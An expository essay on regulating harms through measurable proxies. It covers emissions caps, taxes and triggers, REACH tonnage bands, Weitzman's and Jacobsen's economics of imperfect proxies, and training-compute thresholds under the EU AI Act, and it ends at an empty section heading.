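# Regulating by measured quantity: when caps and thresholds on inputs or outputs diverge from the hazard

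## Regulating a measured quantity in place of the harm

A government that wants to reduce a harm often regulates a proxy, a quantity that officials can count and that they believe moves with the harm. Environmental agencies count tons of sulphur dioxide because no instrument can measure the illness that one power station causes. Fisheries agencies count the days a boat spends at sea. Since 2023, governments have begun to regulate artificial intelligence in the same way, with rules that place duties on developers according to how much computation went into training a model. Whether such a rule protects anyone depends on how closely the proxy follows the harm and on what the rule imposes, which may be a ban, a charge, or only a duty to run some tests.

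### Two chains from input to harm

When a power station burns coal, the sulphur in the coal joins with oxygen to form sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the airways. The gas weighs about twice as much as the sulphur in it, so a plant that burns a million tons of coal a year containing 2% sulphur emits close to 40,000 tons of the gas. Wind carries the gas away and dilutes it, and part of it turns into fine particles. People in a town downwind breathe the resulting concentration for an hour or for years, and some fall ill, especially those with asthma or weak hearts.

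Coal is the input here and sulphur dioxide is an output. The sulphur dioxide leads to exposure (how much of the gas reaches people's lungs), and exposure leads to harm. Each step depends on factors that the previous measurement leaves out. A scrubber, which washes the gas out of the smoke, can cut emissions from 40,000 tons to 4,000 without any change in the coal burned. The remaining 4,000 tons will do far more damage near a city than in a desert.

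In ordinary speech, people mix up hazard and risk. A hazard is the capacity of a thing or activity to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given the hazard and the exposure to it. A ton of sulphur dioxide is as hazardous over an empty sea as over a city, but over the sea it poses almost no risk to human health.

AI models have a similar chain. A developer trains a large language model by passing text through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which is enormous. More compute generally lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. A model with a lower loss tends to be more capable, so it might write better software or answer harder chemistry questions. People then use the model, a few of them to break into computer networks, and some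 of that use does harm. The hazard in this chain is the model's capability. A model that can find flaws in banking software is as hazardous on a locked server as on the open internet, but the risk is much lower on the server.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. Researchers have charted the relationship between compute and loss over many training runs and found regularities called scaling laws. Loss predicts capability less reliably. On some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones, and on others the score has jumped while the loss fell only gradually. The link from capability to risk is probably the weakest, because so much of it depends on factors outside the model, such as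 how many people have the desire and means to do damage, whether the model helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Heim and Koessler also note that more capable models can be more accurate and harder to trick, so harm from malfunction may fall while harm from misuse grows. In 2024 they had no data to show which effect was larger.

### Why regulators measure early in the chain

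When a regulation aims to prevent illness, measurements are cheaper and easier to tie to one company the earlier they are taken in the chain from fuel to illness. A doctor cannot tell which plant set off a patient's asthma attack, and an epidemiologist needs years of records to estimate how many attacks all the plants caused together. A monitor in the town centre gives a reading within the hour, but that reading combines the emissions of every chimney and lorry upwind. A meter in the stack measures the tons emitted by one plant. If the plant has no scrubber, its fuel receipts give nearly the same figure without a meter.

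*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares the quantities an AI law might use by how hard each is to measure, whether an outsider can check it, and when it first becomes available. Outside checks matter because companies have an interest in whether a law covers them. An earlier New York rule on AI let companies decide this for themselves, which led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders could not tell exempt firms from evasive ones. Training compute leaves records outside the company being regulated. Heim and Koessler point out that the firm renting out the chips can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

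A law can require action only on the basis of information available at the time. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and will do so anyway because the budget depends on it. It can test the model's capabilities only once the model exists, and count users only after release. A duty to protect a model from theft during training is of little use if the developer learns only after release that the duty applied. Similarly, a pollution law that applied only once hospital records showed harm would take effect years late.

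The price of measuring early is error, and the error builds up along the chain. Suppose that each of three links has a correlation of 0.8, where 1 would mean that two quantities move in perfect step and 0 that they have no linear relation. If the relations are straight lines and the errors at the links are independent of one another, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the three:

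0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

A fourth link of the same quality would lower it to 0.41. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows how a number can predict the next link in the chain well and the outcome people care about only moderately well.

A second drawback of a proxy early in the causal chain is that it ignores whatever people do later to make the activity safer. A limit on coal gives a plant owner no reason to fit a scrubber, whereas a limit on sulphur dioxide does. Training compute has the same drawback as coal, because it does not reflect whether a developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Regulators addressed the problem for sulphur dioxide by measuring emissions at the stack. AI has no equivalent measurement, and the nearest substitute is a test of what the finished model can do. Such tests come later, cost more and leave more room for dispute.

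### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Legal scholars studied this misfit long before anyone proposed to count computations, by distinguishing rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 is a rule, while "drive with due care" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards, when somebody decides whether the driver was careful. People are more likely to do what the law requires if they can tell in advance what that is, which is a large part of the appeal of a number.

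A numerical limit will catch some harmless cases (over-inclusion), like the driver who does 60 on an empty straight road at dawn, and miss some harmful ones (under-inclusion), like the driver who does 45 in fog. Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler make the same point about compute thresholds for AI, which may cover harmless models if set low and miss dangerous ones if set high. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs either a better proxy or a closer look at the cases the limit catches.

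Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A single-number threshold misfires mostly because it is simple, not because its content is fixed in advance. Legislators could write a more detailed rule for sulphur dioxide, weighting each ton by the number of people downwind, and still fix every term in advance. That rule would fit the harm better, but it would be more complex and measurement would cost more. Sunstein (1995), in *Problems with Rules*, suggests among other remedies that officials and citizens should have legitimate room to soften a rule's hard edges. This helps harmless cases that fall on the wrong side of the threshold, but it gives up some of the predictability that makes a single number attractive.

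### Caps, taxes and triggers

A regulator who has chosen a quantity can cap it, tax it, or use it as a trigger threshold. A cap is a limit that the quantity may not exceed. Under a cap of 20,000 tons a year, the owner of the plant that emits 40,000 must halve the emissions or shut down part of the plant. A tax puts a price on each unit. At $500 a ton, the owner would owe $20 million for current emissions, and would do best to remove every ton that costs less than $500 to remove and pay the tax on the rest. A trigger threshold is a level above which the activity stays lawful but duties begin. Bommasani and colleagues cite one in the American Clean Air Act. Under one of the Act's programmes, facilities of certain listed kinds, such as chemical plants, need a permit if they emit, or could emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The threshold for all other facilities is 250 tons.

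Triggers are also common outside pollution law. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. Most risks rise gradually, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but a threshold imposes a duty all at once, so a plant that emits 99 tons and one that emits 101 are treated differently for nearly the same pollution.

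How much a poor proxy matters depends on whether it is used for a cap, a tax or a trigger. If the proxy covers harmless activity, a cap stops that activity, a tax makes it more expensive, and a trigger only requires a report or a round of tests, after which the matter can end if the tests find nothing. Heim and Koessler conclude that a cruder proxy should go with less burdensome and less final requirements. They cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose ecological assessments first check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and proceed to a full study only if it does. A trigger does not help when the proxy misses harmful activity, because a harmful case below the threshold escapes the tests and everything they would have led to. Setting a trigger too low therefore does less harm than setting it too high.

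### An example of a trigger: the REACH tonnage bands

The European Union regulates chemicals under REACH, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006). The name stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports a substance must register it and supply information about its properties, and how much information it owes depends on how many tonnes it handles. reachonline.eu's *Article 12* gives the bands:

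| Tonnes a year, per manufacturer or importer | What the company must supply |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nothing (no registration) |
| 1 to 10 | The information in Annex VII |
| 10 to 100 | Annexes VII and VIII |
| 100 to 1,000 | Annexes VII and VIII, and proposals for the tests in Annex IX |
| 1,000 or more | Annexes VII and VIII, and proposals for the tests in Annexes IX and X |

The annexes cover physical and chemical properties and toxicity to people and wildlife, with longer and more expensive studies required in the higher bands. A company that grows into the next band must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency what additional information it now needs. For substances in the lowest band that were already on the market when REACH began, reachonline.eu's *Annex VII* limits the duty to physical and chemical data unless the substance meets certain priority criteria.

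REACH uses tonnage bands to set how thoroughly a company must investigate a substance's hazards. Tonnage is a proxy for exposure and does not measure toxicity. According to the regulation's preamble, volume indicates the potential for people and the environment to be exposed, and only companies above a certain volume should have to assess the hazards, so that they can carry the burden. Stricter measures, such as bans and authorisation requirements, depend on what is known about the substance and its risks. Training compute is a proxy for hazard instead of exposure, because it indicates what a model can do but is a much weaker indicator of how many people will use the model or for what.

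The bands produce both kinds of misfit. A company that makes 2,000 tonnes of a mild substance must submit the full set of studies, while one that makes 900 kilograms of a potent poison need not register it. Because tonnage is counted per company, ten importers could each bring in 900 kilograms of the same substance, nine tonnes in all, without any of them having to register. People also take in many chemicals at once, and National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* describes the law's focus on single substances as a recognised limitation. In April 2026, the European Commission gave up its plan for a full revision of REACH. According to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), it could still propose heavier data requirements for the low tonnage bands by amending the annexes, without reopening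 the law itself.

### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Developers can work the total out from the design of the model and the amount of training data. For most large language models a short approximation is enough:

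training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token and makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 operations.

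A model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) and 15 trillion training tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just under 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A model with the same number of parameters would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion training tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token would therefore also take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same data.

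For a model this close to the threshold, it matters what counts as training. After the main run, called pre-training, developers usually train the model further on smaller sets of examples to make it more useful, which is called fine-tuning. The preamble to the AI Act includes fine-tuning in the count, but Heim and Koessler would leave it out. In 2024 they put it at about 1% of the main run in the usual case and about 14% in the largest they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. An extra 14% would take the model above from 9 × 10²⁴ to about 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting is not critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That seems right for the field as a whole, but for a developer at 90% of the threshold, the method can determine whether the model crosses it.

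A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The difference is the same as that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. Nvidia's A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, and Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, training the model in the example would take one chip about 900 years, or 10,000 chips a little under five weeks. Chips run below their peak speed in real training. At 40% of peak, the same training would take 10,000 chips about twelve weeks, but the total would still be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

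President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set one reporting threshold in total operations for training runs and another in operations per second for computing clusters. The cluster threshold applied to possessing the hardware, which the owner might use to train new models or only to run existing ones.

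## What is lost when the quantity tracks harm imperfectly

Economists measure the loss from a badly fitting regulation as the monetary value society forgoes compared with an ideal rule, under which everyone who does harm takes its full cost into account. Most of the theory is about caps and taxes. The calculation for a trigger threshold is simpler and needs only the probability of a hazard, the size of the harm it would cause and the cost of acting.

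### Caps against taxes

A regulator who knew every cost and benefit in advance could get the same result with a cap or a tax. Suppose the power station that emits 40,000 tons of sulphur dioxide a year would have to spend $500 to remove the 20,000th ton. A tax of $500 a ton would lead the owner to remove 20,000 tons, and so would an emissions cap of 20,000 tons. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked which does better when the regulator must commit before knowing what the clean-up will cost. The owner learns the true cost later and can adjust how much to remove under a tax, but not under a cap.

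Suppose the regulator's best estimate is that the 20,000th ton costs $500 to remove, but the actual cost is equally likely to be $100 higher or $100 lower. The cost of removing one more ton rises by $20 with every thousand tons removed. Under the cap, the owner removes 20,000 tons either way. Under the $500 tax, the owner removes 15,000 tons if costs turn out high and 25,000 if they turn out low.

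If every ton does $500 of harm, however many tons there are, the taxed owner removes exactly the right amount. When costs are high, the cap makes the owner remove 5,000 tons that each cost up to $100 more to remove than the harm they would have done, which wastes $250,000. When costs are low, the cap leaves 5,000 tons in the air that were worth removing, and the loss is again $250,000.

If the harm of one more ton climbs quickly, by $60 for each extra thousand tons emitted, the best amount to remove when costs are high is 18,750 tons. The cap removes 1,250 tons too many and loses $62,500, while the tax removes 3,750 tons too few and loses $562,500. Each policy loses the same amount when costs turn out low.

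Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of a tax over a cap is

Δ = σ²B″ / 2C″² + σ² / 2C″

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, the cost of removing one more ton. C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the owner removes more. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of removing one more ton changes, and it is zero or negative because each ton removed does no more good than the one before. The term σ²/2C″ is the money the owner saves by adapting to the true cost, and the term with B″ is the benefit lost because emissions miss the target. In the example, σ² is 100² and C″ is 20, with amounts in thousands of tons, so Δ is +$250,000 when B″ is 0 and −$500,000 when B″ is −60. A tax is better if marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit, and a cap is better if it is less steep. The formula is exact when marginal cost and marginal benefit are straight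 lines, and a fair approximation for small errors when they are not.

Fixing a quantity makes the most sense where things suddenly get much worse past some point. Weitzman's examples include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and an emergency airlift, where setting a price for flights might bring too few planes. A hard limit on training compute would need a similar argument that harm rises steeply beyond a certain amount. Weitzman thinks fixing the quantity would be foolish where each unit does about the same harm.

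The slope of marginal cost also matters. If it is nearly flat, a slight error in the tax sends the quantity far off target. If it is very steep, the owner will do nearly the same under either rule. Weitzman also noticed that Δ, the advantage of prices over quantities, can become hugely negative in more ways than it can become hugely positive. He expected planners who do not know the slopes well to often choose quantities to avoid very bad mistakes.

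A tax has a further advantage when there are many plants. All the owners face the same price, so those who can clean up cheaply do more and the others do less, and the regulator does not need to know which are which. This advantage grows with the number of plants whose costs are independent. Tradable permits keep much of the saving under a cap, because the regulator fixes the total and owners buy and sell the right to emit. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* adds that fixed quotas can do better than tradable ones if the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, as may be true of tons of sulphur dioxide emitted in different places.

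Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, finds that when governments affect one another's pollution, each should still compare the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost, so long as their uncertainties are independent.

### Uncertainty about the harm itself

Weitzman's formula does not include the regulator's uncertainty about benefits, meaning the harm that each ton removed would have done, and for a proxy this is the important uncertainty. If a ton turns out to be twice as harmful as the regulator thought, owners do not change what they do under a cap or a tax, because they respond only to their own costs. The average loss from the mistake is the same under both. A quantity that tracks harm poorly therefore makes both caps and taxes less valuable, but is not by itself a reason to prefer one to the other.

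This holds only if errors about harm are independent of errors about cost. Suppose, in the version of the example where the harm per ton does not depend on the total, that a ton does $600 of harm in years when costs are $100 higher than expected and $400 in years when they are $100 lower. Removing 20,000 tons is then right every year. The cap achieves that, and the tax, previously the better choice, now loses $250,000. Harm and cost might rise together in a hot summer without wind, if demand for power made it expensive to cut emissions while the still air kept the gas over the town.

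In a footnote, Weitzman corrects the formula by replacing the σ² in its last term with σ² − 2σ_cb, where σ_cb is the covariance between the errors in marginal cost and marginal benefit. In the example, if harm varied by only $50 either way, rising and falling with costs, the cap and the tax would perform equally well.

In *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, Stavins (1996) argued that economists were wrong to treat uncertainty about benefits as irrelevant to the choice between a tax and a quantity limit. He found that, with plausible numbers, a correlation between uncertainty about benefits and uncertainty about costs can change the recommendation from a tax to a quantity limit. He thought the opposite change was less likely. A regulator with a poor proxy therefore needs to know when it fails. If the proxy underestimates harm when compliance is unusually expensive, a tax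 lets people cut back less just when the harm is greater than measured.

### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

Weitzman's formula ranks two ways of using a quantity, but it does not give the loss from choosing a quantity that tracks harm poorly. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate that loss with little more than a regression, the standard technique for fitting a line through data points.

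The model is a market with many products, each of which does a different amount of harm per unit to people other than the buyer. The ideal policy is a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax on each product equal to the harm it does per unit. A tax based on a proxy, such as a car's fuel-economy rating, is too high for some products and too low for others. The tax error, e, is the gap between a product's tax and its harm.

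If the tax on a product is $10 per unit too high, and buyers give up 3 units for every extra dollar on the price, they give up 30 units they should have bought. Those units were worth between $0 and $10 more to buyers than they cost society, harm included, so the average loss is $5 per unit and the total is $150. If the tax is $20 too high, buyers give up 60 units at an average loss of $10, for a total of $600. Doubling the error quadruples the loss because it doubles both the number of units given up and the average loss on each. A tax that is too low does the same damage by leading people to buy units that cost society more than they are worth to the buyers.

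If s is the number of units that buyers give up per dollar, then

loss from one product = ½ × s × e²

When s is the same for every product and a tax on one product does not shift sales to another, the total loss is ½ × s times the sum of the squared tax errors. The regulator therefore wants the tax schedule that makes this sum smallest. If the tax has to be a straight-line function of the measured quantity, the best schedule is the ordinary least-squares regression line of harm on that quantity, because it minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between each product's harm and the line. These gaps, called residuals, are the tax errors.

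R-squared is the share of the variation in one quantity that a regression on another explains, from 0 to 1. To see why it also measures the success of a policy, compare the proxy tax with a cruder one that charges every product the average harm. Write TSS for the sum of squared differences between each product's harm and the average, and SSR for the sum of squared residuals. The uniform tax loses ½ × s × TSS, the proxy tax loses ½ × s × SSR, and the ideal tax loses nothing. The share of the ideal policy's gain over the uniform tax that the proxy tax recovers is

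(½ s TSS − ½ s SSR) / ½ s TSS = 1 − SSR / TSS = R-squared

The response of buyers, s, cancels out, so an analyst can calculate the share without knowing anything about demand. The analyst needs to know about demand only to express the loss in dollars.

### A worked example

In this example, four products have measured quantities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. In case A their harms are 2, 4, 6 and 12. In case B the same harms come in the order 6, 2, 4 and 12. Both cases have an average harm of 6 and a total sum of squares (TSS) of 56. The regression line for harm is 3.2 × quantity − 2 in case A and 2 × quantity + 1 in case B.

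| Measured quantity | Harm, case A | Tax, case A | Error, case A | Harm, case B | Tax, case B | Error, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | +0.4 | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7.6 | +1.6 | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.8 | −1.2 | 12 | 9 | −3 |

The squared errors add up to 4.8 in case A, so R-squared is 1 − 4.8/56, or 0.91. In case B they add up to 36, so R-squared is 0.36. The proxy tax recovers about nine tenths of the possible gain in case A and little more than a third in case B, although total harm is the same in both.

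With a single measured quantity, R-squared is the square of the correlation. The three-link chain worked out earlier has an end-to-end correlation of 0.51, so its R-squared is 0.26, and a tax at the start of the chain would recover about a quarter of the gain.

A tax on a proxy with a low R-squared may still remove much of the loss, because even a uniform tax may do so. If s is 1 and buyers do not switch between products, the loss in this example is 100 with no tax, 28 with a uniform tax of 6, and 2.4 in case A or 18 in case B with the proxy tax. Even the poor proxy in case B therefore removes 82% of the loss, and most of that reduction comes from the average level of the tax.

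A high R-squared can also mislead, because it describes the best-fitting line, which the regulator may not have used. If the regulator sets taxes expecting case A but case B is true, the policy recovers 23% of the gain instead of 36%. Finding the best line would be difficult for AI, because fitting harm to training compute would require measuring the harm from each of many models, and nobody appears to have assembled such data.

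### What the result assumes

Jacobsen and colleagues need several assumptions for R-squared to have this meaning:

- The harm done by one unit of each product stays the same whatever the tax.
- Demand responds to price in a straight line over the relevant range.
- Tax errors are unrelated to how strongly buyers respond to a product's own price.
- Products that are close substitutes do not have more similar tax errors than other pairs do.

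The model also leaves out new and redesigned products, so it does not count the cost when firms change a product to look better on the measured quantity.

Some failures are easy to repair. If buyers of some products respond more strongly than buyers of others, giving those products more weight in the regression restores the result. Random noise in the data on harm makes R-squared too low, but an analyst who knows the amount of noise can correct for it. For example, if a tenth of the variation in the data is noise, an R-squared of 0.36 should be corrected to 0.40.

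When close substitutes tend to have the same tax error, R-squared understates the share of the ideal tax's benefit that the proxy tax recovers. Buyers would rarely have switched between products with different errors anyway, so the ideal tax has less of an advantage. R-squared overstates the share when close substitutes tend to have similar measured quantities, because buyers then switch mainly among products that the proxy tax treats alike. Cars have both tendencies, which partly offset each other.

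### Four proxies measured

Jacobsen and colleagues tried the method on four American cases, with very different results. One concerns a noisy test. The Environmental Protection Agency began measuring cars' fuel economy in 1978 by running them on a kind of treadmill. In 2008 it adopted a more realistic procedure for the labels that buyers see, but the federal fuel-economy standards kept the old ratings for political reasons. Judged by the new test, the old one had understated a car's lifetime fuel cost by $1,700 on average, and by $500 to $4,250 depending on the model.

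For the few hundred vehicles that the agency had tested both ways, a regression of the new ratings on the old ones gives an R-squared above 0.97. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that a policy based on the old test achieves more than 95% of the gain possible with the accurate test. The errors are large in dollars but small compared with the differences between cars. The conclusion holds only if the regulator knows that the old ratings are too generous on average and corrects for it. Otherwise the standard would be too lax for every car.

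A car's lifetime carbon dioxide emissions depend on how much fuel it burns per mile and how many miles it lasts, but fuel-economy standards ignore the miles. Jacobsen and colleagues calculated average lifetime fuel use for each model by matching odometer readings from California's smog inspections to registration records showing when each vehicle left the road. Regressing lifetime fuel use on the fuel-economy rating gave an R-squared of 0.29, and most of their other specifications gave values between about 0.2 and 0.3. Rules based on fuel economy alone therefore recover roughly a quarter to a third of what a tax that also counted longevity would achieve.

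For cars of the 1990 model year, with carbon dioxide priced at $40 a ton, the ideal tax on each model would have produced a gain of about $3.5 billion. The best tax based on fuel economy alone would have produced $0.8 billion. When Jacobsen and colleagues varied the pattern of substitution between models, the fuel-economy tax's share of the ideal gain stayed between 0.19 and 0.27. They think even these figures overstate the benefit of fuel-economy standards, which raise the price of inefficient cars relative to efficient ones but do not raise the overall price of cars, and so miss the gain that a uniform tax would bring.

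More detailed rules barely helped. Separate lines for cars and trucks raised R-squared by about 0.01 at most, and adding the vehicle's footprint (the area between its wheels) raised it by less than 0.05. Neither vehicle type nor footprint is a good guide to how long a vehicle lasts. A regulator can complicate a rule without making it track the harm more closely, if the added details are unrelated to what the proxy leaves out.

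The figure is 0.29 for cars and trucks together, but 0.18 for cars alone and 0.12 for trucks alone. The combined figure is probably higher because the mixture covers a wider range of fuel consumption. A proxy that distinguishes a hatchback from a pickup truck can still be a poor guide to the difference between two hatchbacks. The same caution applies to training compute, which varies much more across all AI models than among those close to a threshold.

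Jacobsen and colleagues also applied the method to electricity prices, where the concern is cost rather than pollution. The cost of generating power changes hour by hour, but most customers pay a flat price. Using 8,784 hourly wholesale prices from 2012 for PJM, a grid that covers parts of 13 eastern and central states, they compared simpler tariffs with one that tracks the cost hourly. A special price for the afternoon peak recovers 4% of the gain from the hourly tariff, and a separate price for each hour of the day recovers about 14%. A different price for every combination of hour, weekday and month recovers 43%, but requires 2,016 prices, each based on four or five hours of data. A utility that had to announce these prices in advance would probably do worse.

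When its assumptions fail, R-squared can badly understate how much of the possible gain a tax achieves, as it does for refrigerators. The emissions from running a refrigerator depend on how much electricity it uses and how dirty the local power supply is, but a national tax based on electricity use doesn't account for the power supply. R-squared is 0.47 with the country divided into three regions and 0.24 with eight. These values suggest that the tax loses most of the possible gain, but the loss is smaller because households choose among the refrigerators sold where they live, and nearly every household will have one whatever it costs. Setting the tax too low on all the refrigerators in a region with dirty power therefore changes few people's choices.

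For this case Jacobsen and colleagues use a statistic called the within-R-squared, which removes the average difference between regions before measuring the fit. It is 0.96 for three regions and 0.90 for eight. If r is a region's emissions per unit of electricity, the share recovered is

1 − variance of r / average of r²

Two equal regions emit r = 1 and r = 2 pounds of carbon dioxide per unit. The variance of r is 0.25 and the average of r² is 2.5, so the tax recovers 90% even though one region is twice as dirty as the other. The share would be lower for a product that people might not buy at all.

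### Placing a single line

A threshold sorts cases into two groups, so the regression method can treat it as a tax with two rates. In the worked example, a line between 3 and 4, with each side charged its average harm (4 below the line and 12 above it), recovers 86% of the gain in both cases. The sliding tax recovers 91% in case A but only 36% in case B. The threshold does better in case B because the measured quantity, though useless for ranking the three smaller products, still picks out the worst one. The position of the line is crucial, however. A line between 1 and 2 would recover nothing in case B, because the average harm is 6 on both sides.

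A threshold is also cheaper to enforce than a tax. To charge a tax, the regulator has to measure every unit, but to enforce a threshold, it only has to know which side of the threshold each case falls on. Weitzman gives the example of an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby streams. Nobody can easily measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can check whether the mine has adopted a required technology.

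Most thresholds bring duties and not tax rates, and officials seldom know in advance how much harm each case will do. At best they can estimate how likely a case of a given size is to be hazardous. The rule is then to act when

probability of hazard, given the measured quantity × loss avoided > cost of acting

Dividing the cost of acting by the loss avoided gives the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. For illustration, if acting would avoid a $1 billion loss, a duty to notify the government that costs the developer or plant owner $100,000 is worthwhile above a probability of 0.01%. A prohibition that costs $100 million in lost benefits is worthwhile only above 10%. If the probability is 0.01% at a measured quantity of 100 and rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in the quantity, the threshold for notification should be 100 and the threshold for prohibition 100,000.

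An official can choose between notification and prohibition without knowing the exact probability of disaster. If the official thinks it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, they can require notification, because its expected benefit exceeds its cost throughout that range. They can also reject prohibition, because its expected benefit is below its cost throughout the range. A larger potential loss could change that result. If $100 billion were at stake, prohibition would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.1%. People who agree about the probability of disaster may therefore disagree about a ban because they disagree about how bad the disaster would be.

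"Loss avoided" is the easiest part of the calculation to abuse. A notification prevents a loss only if officials act on it. If they avert the loss in one hazardous case out of fifty, the expected loss avoided per hazardous case is $20 million instead of $1 billion, and the duty is worth its cost only if more than 0.5% of the cases it covers are hazardous. A prohibition may also avoid less than its supporters claim, if the activity moves elsewhere.

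The proxy is useful in this calculation only if the probability of hazard changes with the measured quantity. If small and large cases are equally likely to be hazardous, the calculation supports prohibiting all of them or none, and any threshold is arbitrary. Even with a good proxy, the probability may never exceed the 10% needed to justify a prohibition. Using the proxy to trigger a closer test can identify a group above 10% at lower cost. Suppose that 1,000 cases exceed the trigger and 10 of them are hazardous. Prohibiting all 1,000 would cost $100 billion and avoid losses of $10 billion. If each case is instead given a test that catches nine in ten hazardous cases and wrongly fails one in twenty harmless ones, about 59 cases fail, of which 9, or about 15%, are hazardous. Prohibiting only those 59 costs roughly $5.9 billion and avoids losses of $9 billion, which leaves about $3.1 billion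 to pay for the tests, or $3.1 million for each of the 1,000 cases.

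## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The European Union, South Korea and three American states have passed laws that use training compute to decide which AI developers owe special duties. The main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ FLOP elsewhere. The 10,000 A100 chips from the earlier example, running at 40% of peak speed, would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 weeks and 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. A developer that crosses either threshold may continue training but must notify an authority, publish documents or assess risks.

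### The European presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider (roughly, the company that develops such a model and offers it in the EU) must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

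Under Article 51 of the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, unless its provider shows otherwise. This presumption can apply before the model is finished.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, applies these rules. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider should estimate total training compute before the main training run and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. If the estimate is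 below the threshold, the provider must keep counting throughout the model's life. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes the method.

Crossing the threshold also ends an exemption for open-source developers. Those who release a model under a free licence and publish its parameters normally don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other businesses.

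### Contesting the presumption, and designation below the line

When a provider notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The provider has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The main evidence is test results or, for an unfinished model, forecasts of them. The Commission will not release a provider from these duties because of its safety measures, because in its view the model still poses the risk that those measures are meant to reduce. The measures can still help the provider meet its duties.

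Because high-impact capabilities are defined by comparison with the most advanced models, the standard rises as the field advances, while the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays fixed. A provider that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 could point to models trained with more than 10²⁶ and argue that its own is much less advanced. The Commission accepts that the standard will rise, and says it will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. Providers just above the threshold should therefore find it easier to contest the presumption as the largest training runs grow, but each must still notify the Commission and make its case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission can reverse its decision if the facts change substantially or the information proves wrong.

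The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, test results and the number of users. Under the annex, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

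The Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, and a provider can contest the classification of a harmless model above it. Providers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold but not of those below it, so the Commission or its experts have to find dangerous models below the threshold themselves. These models are therefore likely to be identified later than harmless ones above the threshold.

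### The 10²³ test for general-purpose models

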